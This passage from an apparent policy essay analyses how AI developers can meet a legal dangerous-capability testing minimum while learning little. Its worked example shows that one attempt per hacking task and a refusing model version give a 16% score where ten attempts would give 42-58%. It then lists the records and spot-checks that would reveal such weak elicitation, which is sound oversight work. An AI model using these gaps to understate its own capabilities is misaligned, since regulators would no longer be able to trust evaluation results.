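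Casper and colleagues consider the related objection that records could lead to more liability and stricter regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people it was necessary, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good reason for the public to want the records, but it doesn't give developers a reason to look for alarming results. For that, their argument relies on other policy goals on their list of 15, including compulsory risk assessments by the developer and by an independent third party.

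In the worked example, the weak test was worth 10.9 more to the developer than the thorough one. If compulsory records add 20 to the cost of a dangerous finding, the gap grows to 14.5, because the thorough test is far more likely to find the danger. If the records also let customers see how weak the weak test was, so that a clean result from it earns the developer nothing, the gap shrinks to 9.6. With these numbers, compulsory records make weak testing more attractive if they cover only findings, and less attractive if they also describe the effort behind each test.

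### How a developer can pass without really testing

A legal minimum can lead careful developers to test less. A developer that used to run ten tests may drop to the four that the law requires, particularly if meeting the minimum helps it in court. The required tests can also go out of date. A set of hacking tasks that challenged models in 2025 may reveal nothing about hundreds of agents working together, and a model may have seen published tasks during training. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's emergency office to be able to add types of reportable incident without new legislation, and a testing minimum would need similar flexibility.

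Weak elicitation is harder to deal with, because the developer can run the required test on time and still learn almost nothing. Suppose a law requires developers to test each model on 50 hacking tasks before release, and to notify the regulator if it solves more than 25% of them. The law doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets or whether to test a version that refuses dangerous requests. One developer's model would perform as follows.

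| Tasks | What happens on each attempt |
|---|---|
| 5 | The model always succeeds |
| 20 | The model has a 15% chance of success |
| 10 | The model refuses, but would have a 15% chance if it tried |
| 15 | The model always fails |

The developer gives the version it plans to sell one attempt at each task. The expected score is 5 + 20 × 0.15 = 8 tasks, or 16%, so the version passes. If the developer allowed ten independent attempts, the chance of solving each of the 20 uncertain tasks at least once would rise to 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The expected score would then be 21 tasks, or 42%, and for a version that doesn't refuse, 29 tasks, or 58%.

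The developer truthfully reports that its model scored 16% on the required test, well below the legal threshold. A regulator who sees only the score has no reason to doubt it. The following records would show how little effort the developer put into the test.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Attempts and computing power per task, here and on benchmarks the developer advertises | The model got one attempt at hacking and perhaps ten at coding |
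| Full transcripts | Ten of the failures were refusals |
| Exact version and date of the model tested, and of the model released | Whether the developer tested an older or weaker version |
| Scores with different numbers of attempts | Whether the score was still rising when testing stopped |
| A list of all runs, including abandoned ones | Whether the developer saw a higher score and reported a lower one |
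| The original test plan and any changes to it | Who reduced the number of attempts, when, and what reason they gave |
| The evaluator's contract, if an outsider ran the test | Whether the developer set the limits or could end the work early |

These records might not show whether the developer made the test weak on purpose, because few people write that down. If the law had required ten attempts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the regulator could prove a violation from the first two records without knowing the motive.

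The regulator could also pick ten of the tasks at random and rerun them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, allowing ten attempts at each. It could expect that version to solve about six, compared with fewer than two at the developer's reported rate. A result like that would justify asking for the rest of the records.
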